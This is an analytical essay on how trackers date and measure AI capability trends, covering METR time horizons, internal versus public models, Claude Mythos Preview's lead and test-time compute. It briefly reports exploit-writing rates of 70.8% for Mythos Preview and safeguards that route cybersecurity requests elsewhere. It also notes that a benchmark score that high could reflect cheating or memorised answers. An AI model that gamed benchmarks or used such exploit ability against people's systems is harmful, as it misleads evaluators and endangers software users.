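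When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration in its series. Another possible explanation METR gave is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If so, the broader series is the less reliable guide to real ability. Someone who builds a dataset from internal results therefore has to decide which companies to cover, as well as which models.

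Including the internal models also affected the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but he argues that the internal models rule this out because progress continued at the faster rate after the jump. This is an advantage of the additional data, but the numerical change was modest. The increase from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times is well within METR's confidence interval, and some of it may reflect having more recent results.

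METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where evidence is missing, and warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

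Information about internal models can reach the public late even when it is not redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is long enough for one more doubling if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

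Later in November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Given the number of sources, the gap is probably real, but Mills gives no benchmark scores from which to calculate its size.

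The evidence from mathematics does not depend on anonymous sources or company benchmarks. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so the objection about repeating the measurement is much weaker here.

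Proofs by internal models are hard to place in a trend dataset. A benchmark score needs a fixed set of tasks and a count of failures, and a list of solved problems has neither. Such a list does not show how many problems the model attempted, and a company is more likely to announce a success than a failure. A proof by an internal model also does not show that public models at the time would have failed at the same problem. The proofs establish a minimum for what internal models can do, but they do not show how many months ahead of public models those models are.

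### How a changing gap affects a trend of public models

The gap between internal and public models can be measured as the difference in their abilities on the same day, or as the time between when a company first reaches a score internally and when a public model reaches it. If that delay stays the same, faster progress widens the difference in ability. Faster progress alone could explain why employees see a larger difference, even if releases take no longer than before.

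The measured rate depends on the time gap between internal and public models, which behaves like the recording delay described earlier. Public progress is slower than internal progress while the gap widens, and faster while it narrows. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models. The table shows the internal doubling time this would imply for different changes in the gap over twelve months of internal progress.

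| Change in the gap over the year | Implied internal doubling time |
|---|---|
| Widens by 3 months | 2.9 months |
| Widens by 1 month | 3.3 months |
| No change | 3.6 months |
| Narrows by 1 month | 3.9 months |
| Narrows by 3 months | 4.8 months |

No one has published the dates that would show which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI's new requirements could slow releases, which would widen the gap. Competition could narrow it, since a company that fears losing customers may release a model sooner after it is ready.

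The gap between the best internal and public models may change abruptly. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It releases each model immediately for nine months, then releases nothing for another nine. Just before the next release, the public frontier has risen by 2.5 doublings in 18 months, for an average doubling time of 7.2 months. If the company then releases its latest model, the total becomes five doublings and the average drops to 3.6 months. The chart shows a plateau and a jump, even though the underlying technology improved steadily. Readers cannot distinguish this from a real pause followed by a breakthrough if the series includes only public models.

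Releases from other developers limit how far the public frontier can fall behind the best internal models. If the second-best company is five months behind the leader and releases its models immediately, the public frontier will stay flat for at most five months after the leader stops releasing. The second company then overtakes the leader's last public model, and the frontier rises again at that company's pace. This limit is weaker if the strongest companies withhold models at the same time, and the employees who spoke to Mills described the same debate at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

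Mills also reports a proposal that would blur the line between public and internal models. Companies would keep their frontier models internal but offer outsiders products built on them for fields such as science, mathematics and enterprise work. A mathematician might then get results from a model without being able to give it arbitrary tasks. METR and Epoch AI could not run their usual tests through such a product, and Arena's visitors could not compare the model's answers with other models' answers. The model would therefore be missing from most of the charts even though it was in commercial use.

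## Which date a result is given

After admitting a model, a tracker has to choose a date for the result. Several events, which can be months apart, happen between the end of training and the day a score appears on a chart. The table lists eight of them in their usual order.

| Event | What its date measures | How easily an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | When the ability first existed | Rarely possible, because only the developer has the records |
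| Internal use | When the developer's own staff could use the model | Rarely possible, unless the developer discloses it |
| Announcement | When the public learned of the model | Easy, because announcements usually carry a date |
| Paper | When the developer documented its methods and results | Easy, but many commercial models have no paper |
| Limited release | When selected partners could use the model | Fairly easy if the developer announces it |
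| Public release | When outsiders in general could use the model | Easy for weights and APIs, harder for gradual launches |
| Evaluation | When a tracker tested the model | Only from the tracker's own records |
| Publication of the score | When readers could know the result | Easy if the tracker keeps a dated log |

The order of testing and release can vary. For example, METR received an early checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (a version saved before the model was final) a week before the public release.

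The earliest dates are closest to when AI gained an ability, but they are the hardest to check. The end of training is also an imprecise date because developers often keep adjusting a model afterwards. The published score may therefore come from a later version than the one that existed on that date.

Announcement dates are easy to check, but a developer can announce a model long before it is ready. A public release date is harder to bring forward because outsiders must be able to use the model by then. The release date can still be ambiguous if the developer opens the model to paying subscribers first and to everyone else weeks later.

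The last two dates depend on the tracker's workload as well as on progress in AI, so they are a poor basis for a trend. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2's score therefore dates from years after the model's release, and a chart ordered by evaluation date would put GPT-2 next to systems from 2025. These dates are still useful for working out what people could have known at the time.

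### Epoch AI's and METR's conventions

Epoch AI defines the "Publication date" field in its database of models as the model's publication, announcement or release date. The definition has no rule for which of the three takes priority when they differ. The older *Epoch Database Guide* uses the same wording and makes the field mandatory. Only 13 of the database's models have no date.

A broad definition of the date is practical for a database that covers both academic systems, which may not have launched, and commercial systems, which may have no paper. But two models with the same date may have reached different stages.

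Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month when it knows only the year and month, and 1 July when it knows only the year. The first rule can produce an error of at most 16 days, and the second an error of up to about six months. Over a long series, these errors should mostly cancel out, but they can reverse the order of two models released in the same year. A reader who sees only the date also cannot tell whether 1 July is the actual date or a default.

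The date can affect which models count as frontier models. The database gives that label to models that were among the top five by training computation when they came out. A model dated several months too late may lose the label because larger models appeared in the meantime.

METR's original paper dates each result to the day the model was first publicly announced, however late METR tests it. According to its log, METR added DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models on 27 June 2025. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, dates DeepSeek-V3 to 26 December 2024 and Qwen2 72B to 7 June 2024. METR therefore published these results 183 and 385 days after the dates it gave them.

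Without this backdating, Qwen2 72B, which has a horizon of about two minutes, would appear in mid-2025 among models with horizons of more than an hour. It would look like a new and very weak model, although it was already a year old.

### Four models with more than one date

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but, because it was worried about misuse, released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. METR's data list GPT-2 under 14 February, 264 days before the full model's release.

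By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the ability had spread beyond the company. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August. If any of those models performed better, GPT-2 might never count as a record in a dataset that uses public release dates. The February date is a better guide to when the ability existed, since the November date marks when anyone could download the full model.

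METR dates its GPT-3 result to 28 May 2020, when OpenAI's paper about the model appeared, but the score comes from a later model, davinci-002. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time METR ran its tests, and Kwa and colleagues explain that OpenAI advertises the two models as equivalent. METR also tested a later substitute for GPT-3.5 and gave its score the original's date.

This is reasonable if the substitutes are equivalent to the originals. If davinci-002 is better than the original GPT-3, the early part of METR's trend is too high and the measured growth is too slow, but the effect would be modest. For example, if the original had half the horizon of davinci-002, METR's fitted doubling time of 207 days would fall by about eight days.

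OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so the public frontier in late 2022 was well behind what OpenAI already had. However, OpenAI kept testing and improving GPT-4 until its release. METR's score is for the March version, and no public measurement shows how the August version would have done on the same tasks.

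OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Under the definition in METR's paper, o3 should have the December date, but METR uses the April date in its data, as does Epoch AI. The April date is defensible because METR tested the model that OpenAI released.

As with Redwood Research's yearly rates, the choice of date affects how much progress is credited to 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. The best FrontierMath score at the start of that year was 2% without o3 and 24% with it, and by the end it was 40.7%. The gain for 2025 is about 39 percentage points if o3 counts from its release, and about 17 if it counts from its announcement.

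### METR's doubling time with different dates

GPT-2 and o3 are the first and last models in METR's original trend, so their dates determine its length. METR's data put GPT-2's horizon at about 2.4 seconds, and Kwa and colleagues give o3 about 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(6,600 / 2.4) = log₂(2,750) ≈ 11.4

The 2,253 days from 14 February 2019 to 16 April 2025 contain 11.4 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 197 days, or 6.5 months. (The earlier, rougher estimate of 190 days used a GPT-2 horizon rounded to 2 seconds.) Dating GPT-2 to the release of its full weights on 5 November 2019 instead shortens the period to 1,989 days and the doubling time to 174 days, or 5.7 months.

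The table also shows the effect of using o3's announcement date. The last column comes from a least-squares line fitted to all the record results from GPT-2 to o3, using METR's horizons and dates except for the changes shown.

| GPT-2's date | o3's date | Doubling time from the two ends | Doubling time from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Public release | 6.5 months | 6.8 months |
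| Announcement | Announcement | 6.1 months | 6.8 months |
| Full weights | Public release | 5.7 months | 6.3 months |
| Full weights | Announcement | 5.4 months | 6.3 months |

The top row uses METR's dates, and its fitted line matches METR's published doubling time of 207 days. It pairs GPT-2's announcement date with o3's release date, which makes the period as long as possible. It therefore gives the slowest progress of the four combinations when measured from the two ends. Using announcement dates for both models gives a doubling time of 6.1 months, and using public release dates for both gives 5.7 months.

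Moving GPT-2 to November removes 264 of the 2,253 days between the two endpoints, which shortens the two-point doubling time by 12%. The doubling time from the fitted line falls by only 7% because the line also depends on eleven other records, whose dates stay the same.

GPT-2 still has a large effect for a single model. The average date of the twelve records is in July 2023, and GPT-2 is dated 1,614 days earlier. It contributes 45% of the sum of squared distances from the average date in the slope formula. Moving GPT-2's date closer to the others makes this sum smaller and the line steeper.

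The date of o3 matters much less to the long-run fit. It is 639 days from the average date and contributes about 7% of the sum, because nine of the twelve records date from March 2023 or later. Dating o3 to December also removes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as a record, because its horizon of about 56 minutes beat every earlier model only if o3 was not yet in the table. Together, these two changes shift the fitted doubling time by less than a day.

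o3's date matters much more over a shorter period. A line through the seven records from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025 has a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If o3 moves to December and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops out, the doubling time falls to about 2.7 months.

GPT-4's date is close to the average, so moving it back to the end of its training would change the long-run doubling time by only about three days. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3's API until November 2021, so a strict public-release rule would move its date almost 18 months later. Using public release dates for both GPT-2 and GPT-3 shortens the fitted doubling time from 6.8 months to about 5.7. The early records are few and far apart, so the long-run rate depends heavily on how their developers gave people access.

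### Mixed dates in one series

An analyst can also mix conventions by combining data from two trackers. METR dates o1 to 5 December 2024, while Epoch AI dates it to 17 December. OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT on the earlier date and through its API on the later one, so either could count as the public release date.

The twelve-day gap between METR's and Epoch AI's dates for o1 makes almost no difference to a six-year trend, but it affects a comparison between models released close together. Both trackers date o1-preview to 12 September 2024, and the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 41 minutes for o1. The implied doubling time is 93 days with METR's date for o1 and about 106 days with Epoch AI's.

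GPT-4 Turbo has a larger discrepancy, of 80 days. Epoch AI's table lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024. METR's data list 6 November 2023 for that model and 25 January 2024 for a later version of GPT-4, so Epoch AI's entry may combine one version's name with another's date. The month in the model's name makes the conflict easier to notice.

Dated version names also keep a tracker from crediting an old model with later improvements. The May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 127.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the September version scores 132.7. Models of that type were improving by about 6 points a year, so the gap equals about eleven months of progress. If a tracker treated the two versions as one model and kept the higher score with the earlier date, it would date that score more than four months too early.

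The date in a model version's name may not be its release date. Anthropic's identifier for Claude 3 Opus ends in 20240229, and Epoch AI uses 29 February 2024 as the release date. METR uses 4 March, the day Anthropic launched the model. These dates are only four days apart, but a developer could leave a finished version unreleased for much longer.

Version names also help later testers find the right model, provided the developer still offers it. For its January 2026 update, METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew them. It could not re-estimate some other models because they were no longer available. Trackers therefore have limited time to correct old scores.

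Preview labels also help prevent dating errors. METR's data list o1-preview and o1 separately. If a tracker merged them and used the preview's date, o1's 41-minute time horizon would appear 84 days too early.

Access to models described as "previews" has varied, though. OpenAI's subscribers could use o1-preview as soon as it came out, whereas the December 2024 preview of o3 was a demonstration of a model the public could not yet use. Epoch AI addresses this in one of its tables by listing "Gemini 3 Pro Preview" with separate columns for date, accessibility and versions. Adding separate columns for the announcement and public release dates would let analysts choose either convention without looking up every model again.

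### Forecasts that depend on a date

The choice of date can determine whether a forecast is right. In a contest that began in August 2021, forecasters predicted the best score on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, as of 30 June 2022. Their central estimate was 12.7%. A result of 50.3% came out on the final day, and the organiser counted it. If the developer had published the result a day later, it would not have counted, even though the model already existed.

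Another forecasting question depends on the date of o3. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, traders in the market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* bet on whether progress would slow down for at least four months before 2026. They disagreed about how to measure this. One pointed out that no model had doubled o3's horizon in the seven months since o3's release. Another replied that GPT-5 had more than doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released less than six months before it.

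On 30 November 2025, the question's author clarified that the answer would be yes if, for four consecutive months, no new model had at least twice the best horizon of six months earlier. The traders assumed o3 should be dated to April 2025. The table applies the rule once with that date and once with o3's announcement date, using METR's estimates from before its January 2026 update.

| New model in 2025 | Horizon | Best six months earlier, with o3 in April | Best six months earlier, with o3 in December |
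|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 9 July | 109 minutes | 41 minutes (doubled) | 94 minutes (not doubled) |
| GPT-5, 7 August | 138 minutes | 41 minutes (doubled) | 94 minutes (not doubled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | 122 minutes | 56 minutes (doubled) | 94 minutes (not doubled) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November | 173 minutes | 94 minutes (not doubled) | 94 minutes (not doubled) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 289 minutes | 94 minutes (doubled) | 94 minutes (doubled) |

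If o3 is dated to April, there is never a gap of four months between doublings, so the answer is no. If it is dated to December, no model meets the condition between Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, a gap of six months, so the answer is yes. The definition in METR's paper supports the December date, but the dates in METR's data support April, so a bettor could have cited METR for either answer.

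A question's author can avoid some of these disputes by setting separate deadlines for a model's release and for its score. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 28 February 2026 and uses the scores that METR had reported by 30 April. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified because Google released it on 19 February and METR added its score on 15 April. GPT-5.4 did not qualify because it came out on 5 March, even though METR added its score on 10 April, before Gemini's.

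The author also has to define "release." A Manifold question about Anthropic's next flagship model counts a model only when the public can use it, and excludes models that Anthropic has only announced or offered in a limited preview. Under that wording, o3's release date would be April 2025.

Even if release is defined precisely, some released models may not have been tested by the deadline. In the survey about 2025, the final answer for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, came from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Both were public before the end of the year, so the recorded score may understate what public models could do by then.

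## Claude Mythos Preview under different rules

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. METR tested a different version from the one Anthropic's partners received, and the public first got a comparable model two months later under a different name. Maintainers of a trend dataset therefore have to decide whether to count Mythos Preview, which version to list, and which date to give that version.

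| Date in 2026 | Event | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start to use the model | Early |
| March | METR tests the model | Early |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access | April |
| 8 May | METR publishes its estimate | Early |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5 to the public | Successor |

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and partners could use it only for cybersecurity. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that a model from this tier was first widely released on 9 June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity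 and biology.

The first and last dates are 105 days apart. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models, that is almost one doubling.

### Measurements of the two versions

METR put the early version's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The day it added the model to its list, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost a year of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. The lower end is below the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the early version may not have been a record.

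The April version's best-known result is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of the ECI's method. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and they differ in how many attempts a model gets. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, and the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. A tracker with a single row for "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore list either version's result, and the two are months of progress apart.

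The two versions caused confusion at the time. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, pooled the available cyber results and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used the weaker version, and that scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate the two models. Harder benchmarks later showed a large gap between them. Both explanations for the early finding are plausible, but the public results do not show how much each contributed.

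For general ability, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal scores to the external ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

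The lead is much smaller when all developers are included. *How good is Mythos?* estimated a score for Mythos Preview on the public ECI and found the model one month ahead of the overall trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks put it two months ahead. Part of the jump on Anthropic's own chart may have been Anthropic catching up with other developers. On Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, Opus 4.6 has a public ECI score of 156, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month later, has 160.

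### Slope ratios and the choice of breakpoint

To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits its frontier at a chosen model, the breakpoint, and fits a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the breakpoint is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. The slopes before the break are almost identical, so the difference comes from the slopes after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope covers only the 61 days between the release of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview.

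A simplified version shows why the window matters. Suppose every model up to the breakpoint is on a line that rises s points a year, and the newest model is E points above that line, w years after the breakpoint. Then

slope ratio = 1 + E / (s × w)

With E at 5.8 and s at 13.6, the ratio is 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6 and 2.2 for a break at Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before the announcement. The second ratio is lower because the same jump is spread over a longer window. Anthropic's published ratios differ because it fits its lines to the actual scores, which do not all lie on one line, and re-estimates those scores as it adds data.

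Anthropic checked that the ratio was fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score has wide error bars.

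### The lead with a June date

A model's lead over a trend is the number of months between its recorded date and the date when the trend line would have reached the model's score. Each month added to the recorded date therefore shortens the lead by a month. Moving the date from 7 April to 9 June, which is 63 days later, would shorten it by about 2.1 months.

| Index | Lead if dated 7 April | Lead if dated 9 June |
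|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months | 4.9 months |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 5.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Public ECI, all developers | 1 to 2 months | −1.1 to −0.1 months |

The 90% interval for the cyber lead shifts from 3–13 months to roughly 1–11 months. Mythos Preview's estimated lead in general ability disappears when the comparison includes all developers. *How good is Mythos?* acknowledges as a problem that its estimate dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by general availability.

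The June date also reduces the slope ratios. The old line keeps rising until 9 June, so the distance above it falls from 5.8 points to 3.5, and the window gets longer. With the simplified formula, the ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.7 for a break at Opus 4.6, and from 2.2 to 1.5 for a break at Opus 4.5.

For cybersecurity, even 9 June may be too early. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Fable 5 detects most cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its cyber performance is similar to that model's. When Anthropic tested the models on Firefox with safeguards off, Mythos Preview wrote a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A strict public-release rule would leave Mythos Preview's cyber ability undated until the public could use a model that matched it. Each month of delay would cut its lead by a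 month, and the lead would reach zero in early November.

The public later received a model with better general ability than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 an AECI score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where its safeguards do not intervene. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend in June as Mythos Preview had been in April, so a tracker of public models would record a jump of about the same size two months later.

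A tracker could make the opposite mistake by dating the April version's score to 24 February. That would extend the cyber lead to 8.4 months, but staff began using the weaker early version in February, not the April one.

### A doubling time of 24 days

On the day of the announcement, a commenter on an internet forum converted scores on SWE-bench Verified into time horizons. Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% became 6 hours and Mythos Preview's 93.9% became 34.4 hours, a 5.7-fold increase in the 61 days since the release of Opus 4.6. The doubling time is

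61 / log₂(5.7) = 61 / 2.51 ≈ 24 days

This compares the public release of Opus 4.6 with the limited release of Mythos Preview. If the new ability counts only from 9 June, when the public could use a model at least as good, the interval is 124 days and the doubling time is 49 days. With the same scores, growth still looks very fast, but the rate is half as high.

Dating Mythos Preview to 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access to it, would leave an interval of 19 days and a doubling time of less than 8 days. This is invalid because it compares an internal date for Mythos Preview with the public release date of Opus 4.6. Staff could presumably use Opus 4.6 before its release too. If they had it for 42 days, the same time they had Mythos Preview before its announcement, the internal dates would be 61 days apart and the doubling time would again be 24 days. Internal dates are also often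 unavailable for older models. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release.

The scores are a bigger problem than the dates. An audit by OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *How good is Mythos?* points out that a model might not be able to score above 83.6% without luck, cheating or memorised answers, and that a model scoring 93.9% must have passed more than half of the faulty tasks. The commenter also recognised that the converted horizons could be far off, because nobody knew the benchmark's true ceiling.

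METR's estimates give a very different rate over the same period. They rise from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is 0.4 of a doubling in 61 days, or a doubling time of about 147 days. The true doubling time is probably shorter, because METR tested the early version and 16 hours is a minimum.

### Opus 4.7 on and off the frontier

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. The company conceded that the new model was the weaker of the two, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 is the next record after Opus 4.6 if a tracker of Anthropic's models requires public release, but it is not a record if the tracker counts limited releases.

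| Model | Access | Record if limited release counts | Record if public release is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Public | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Partners | Yes | Not eligible |
| Opus 4.7 | Public | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Public | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | Partners / public | Yes, as Mythos 5 | Yes, as Fable 5 |

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old AECI line, which is within the line's normal variation. As of late April, Anthropic's public models continued the old trend, but including Mythos Preview produced a sharp break. In the simplified formula with a break at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio is 1.4 if the frontier ends at Opus 4.7 and 3.6 if it ends at Mythos Preview.

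Anthropic uses the broader rule. It plots Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on its chart but leaves them out of the slope calculation, so neither model changed the published ratios. Excluding them follows from the definition of a frontier, but it meant that two results close to the old trend could not count as evidence against an acceleration. Anthropic still published their scores on a set of 11 evaluations, which were 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 155.5 for Opus 4.8, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

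The choice does not affect a frontier that includes every developer. According to Epoch AI, Opus 4.7 scores 157 on the public ECI and ranked third at its release. GPT-5.4, public since March, was already ahead of it.

### A faster trend or one larger model

Anthropic's rate of progress may really have increased. If so, later models should keep to a steeper line, and something lasting should be driving the improvement. The most discussed possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research, but Anthropic argued in April that this did not explain the jump. The people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but progress also depends on computing power, and Anthropic calculated that the overall gain was less than twofold. Several of the model's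 reported major discoveries also turned out to be smaller than they first seemed.

The public cannot check the interviews because Anthropic did not publish the details of the research, although it gave external reviewers more information. The company also had an interest in the answer, since a twofold acceleration due to AI would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Even if people made all the advances, progress could have accelerated for other reasons, such as more computing power or better research methods.

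The other reading is that Mythos Preview was a much larger model, which raised the level of the trend once without changing its slope. Mowshowitz took this view in April in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reasoning that since Opus 4.7 was on the old line, Mythos Preview was above it because of its size. This reading holds only if Mythos Preview was unusually large for its date, smaller models stay near the old line, and the next model of the same size improves at the old pace.

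Anthropic has not published the model's size, but the other two conditions held at first. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview, and the old trend line would have risen 2.3 points in the 63 days between their launches. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after a single upward shift. In the same document, METR, relying partly on 38 of its hardest software tasks, describes Mythos 5 as a roughly on-trend advance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model was still not more capable overall than Fable 5 in July.

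However, two models are weak evidence about a slope. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is 157.3 to 165.4, so the true gain over Mythos Preview could be several times the expected 2.3 points, or there could be no gain.

By November there was more evidence of a lasting acceleration, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In April, Mowshowitz had favoured the explanation based on size, but he no longer thought a single jump was enough of an explanation because of Anthropic's later internal models.

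A single jump could still account for much of METR's estimate. At the old rate, scores would rise by 13.6 points in a year. If the records are numerous and evenly spread, a jump of 5.8 points halfway through the year adds 8.7 points to the rise in a least-squares fit, bringing it to 22.3. The measured rate would then be 1.6 times the old one, which is inside METR's interval but below its central estimate. To reach 1.9 in this simplified case, Anthropic's other models would also have to improve faster than the old trend.

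## How much computation a system may use at test time

Even after a tracker settles on a model's version and date, it may have several scores to choose from. Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task, can differ by a factor of more than a hundred between two runs of the same model on the same benchmark, and more of it usually means a higher score. The choice of score has mattered more since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

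### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more computation at test time is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google systems on the same puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length, used 138,000. The extra reasoning is not always necessary, but on harder puzzles it gives the model more chance to notice and correct mistakes.

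A developer can also run the model several times and take the most common answer. Voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, a vote among five attempts raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, so it suits mathematics better than software.

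A system can also use a checker, either a second model or a set of software tests, to choose its best attempt. The gain depends on how accurately the checker identifies correct answers. With a perfect checker, a system that makes a hundred attempts at a problem needs only one of them to be correct.

The attempts can also build on one another. In a refinement loop, the model gets feedback on a draft and tries again. Chollet and colleagues report that a loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

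The best method depends on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. Separate attempts in parallel helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tests where the model works in a computer environment that keeps the model's changes from one step to the next, so a fresh attempt discards earlier work.

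### What pass@k measures

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. An evaluator normally makes n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With six attempts, two successes and k = 3, there are 20 possible groups, of which 4 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 80%. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

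Estimating the chance of success in three attempts directly from the observed success rate gives too low a figure on average, because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn more than once. Here the observed rate is one third, so this method gives 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%.

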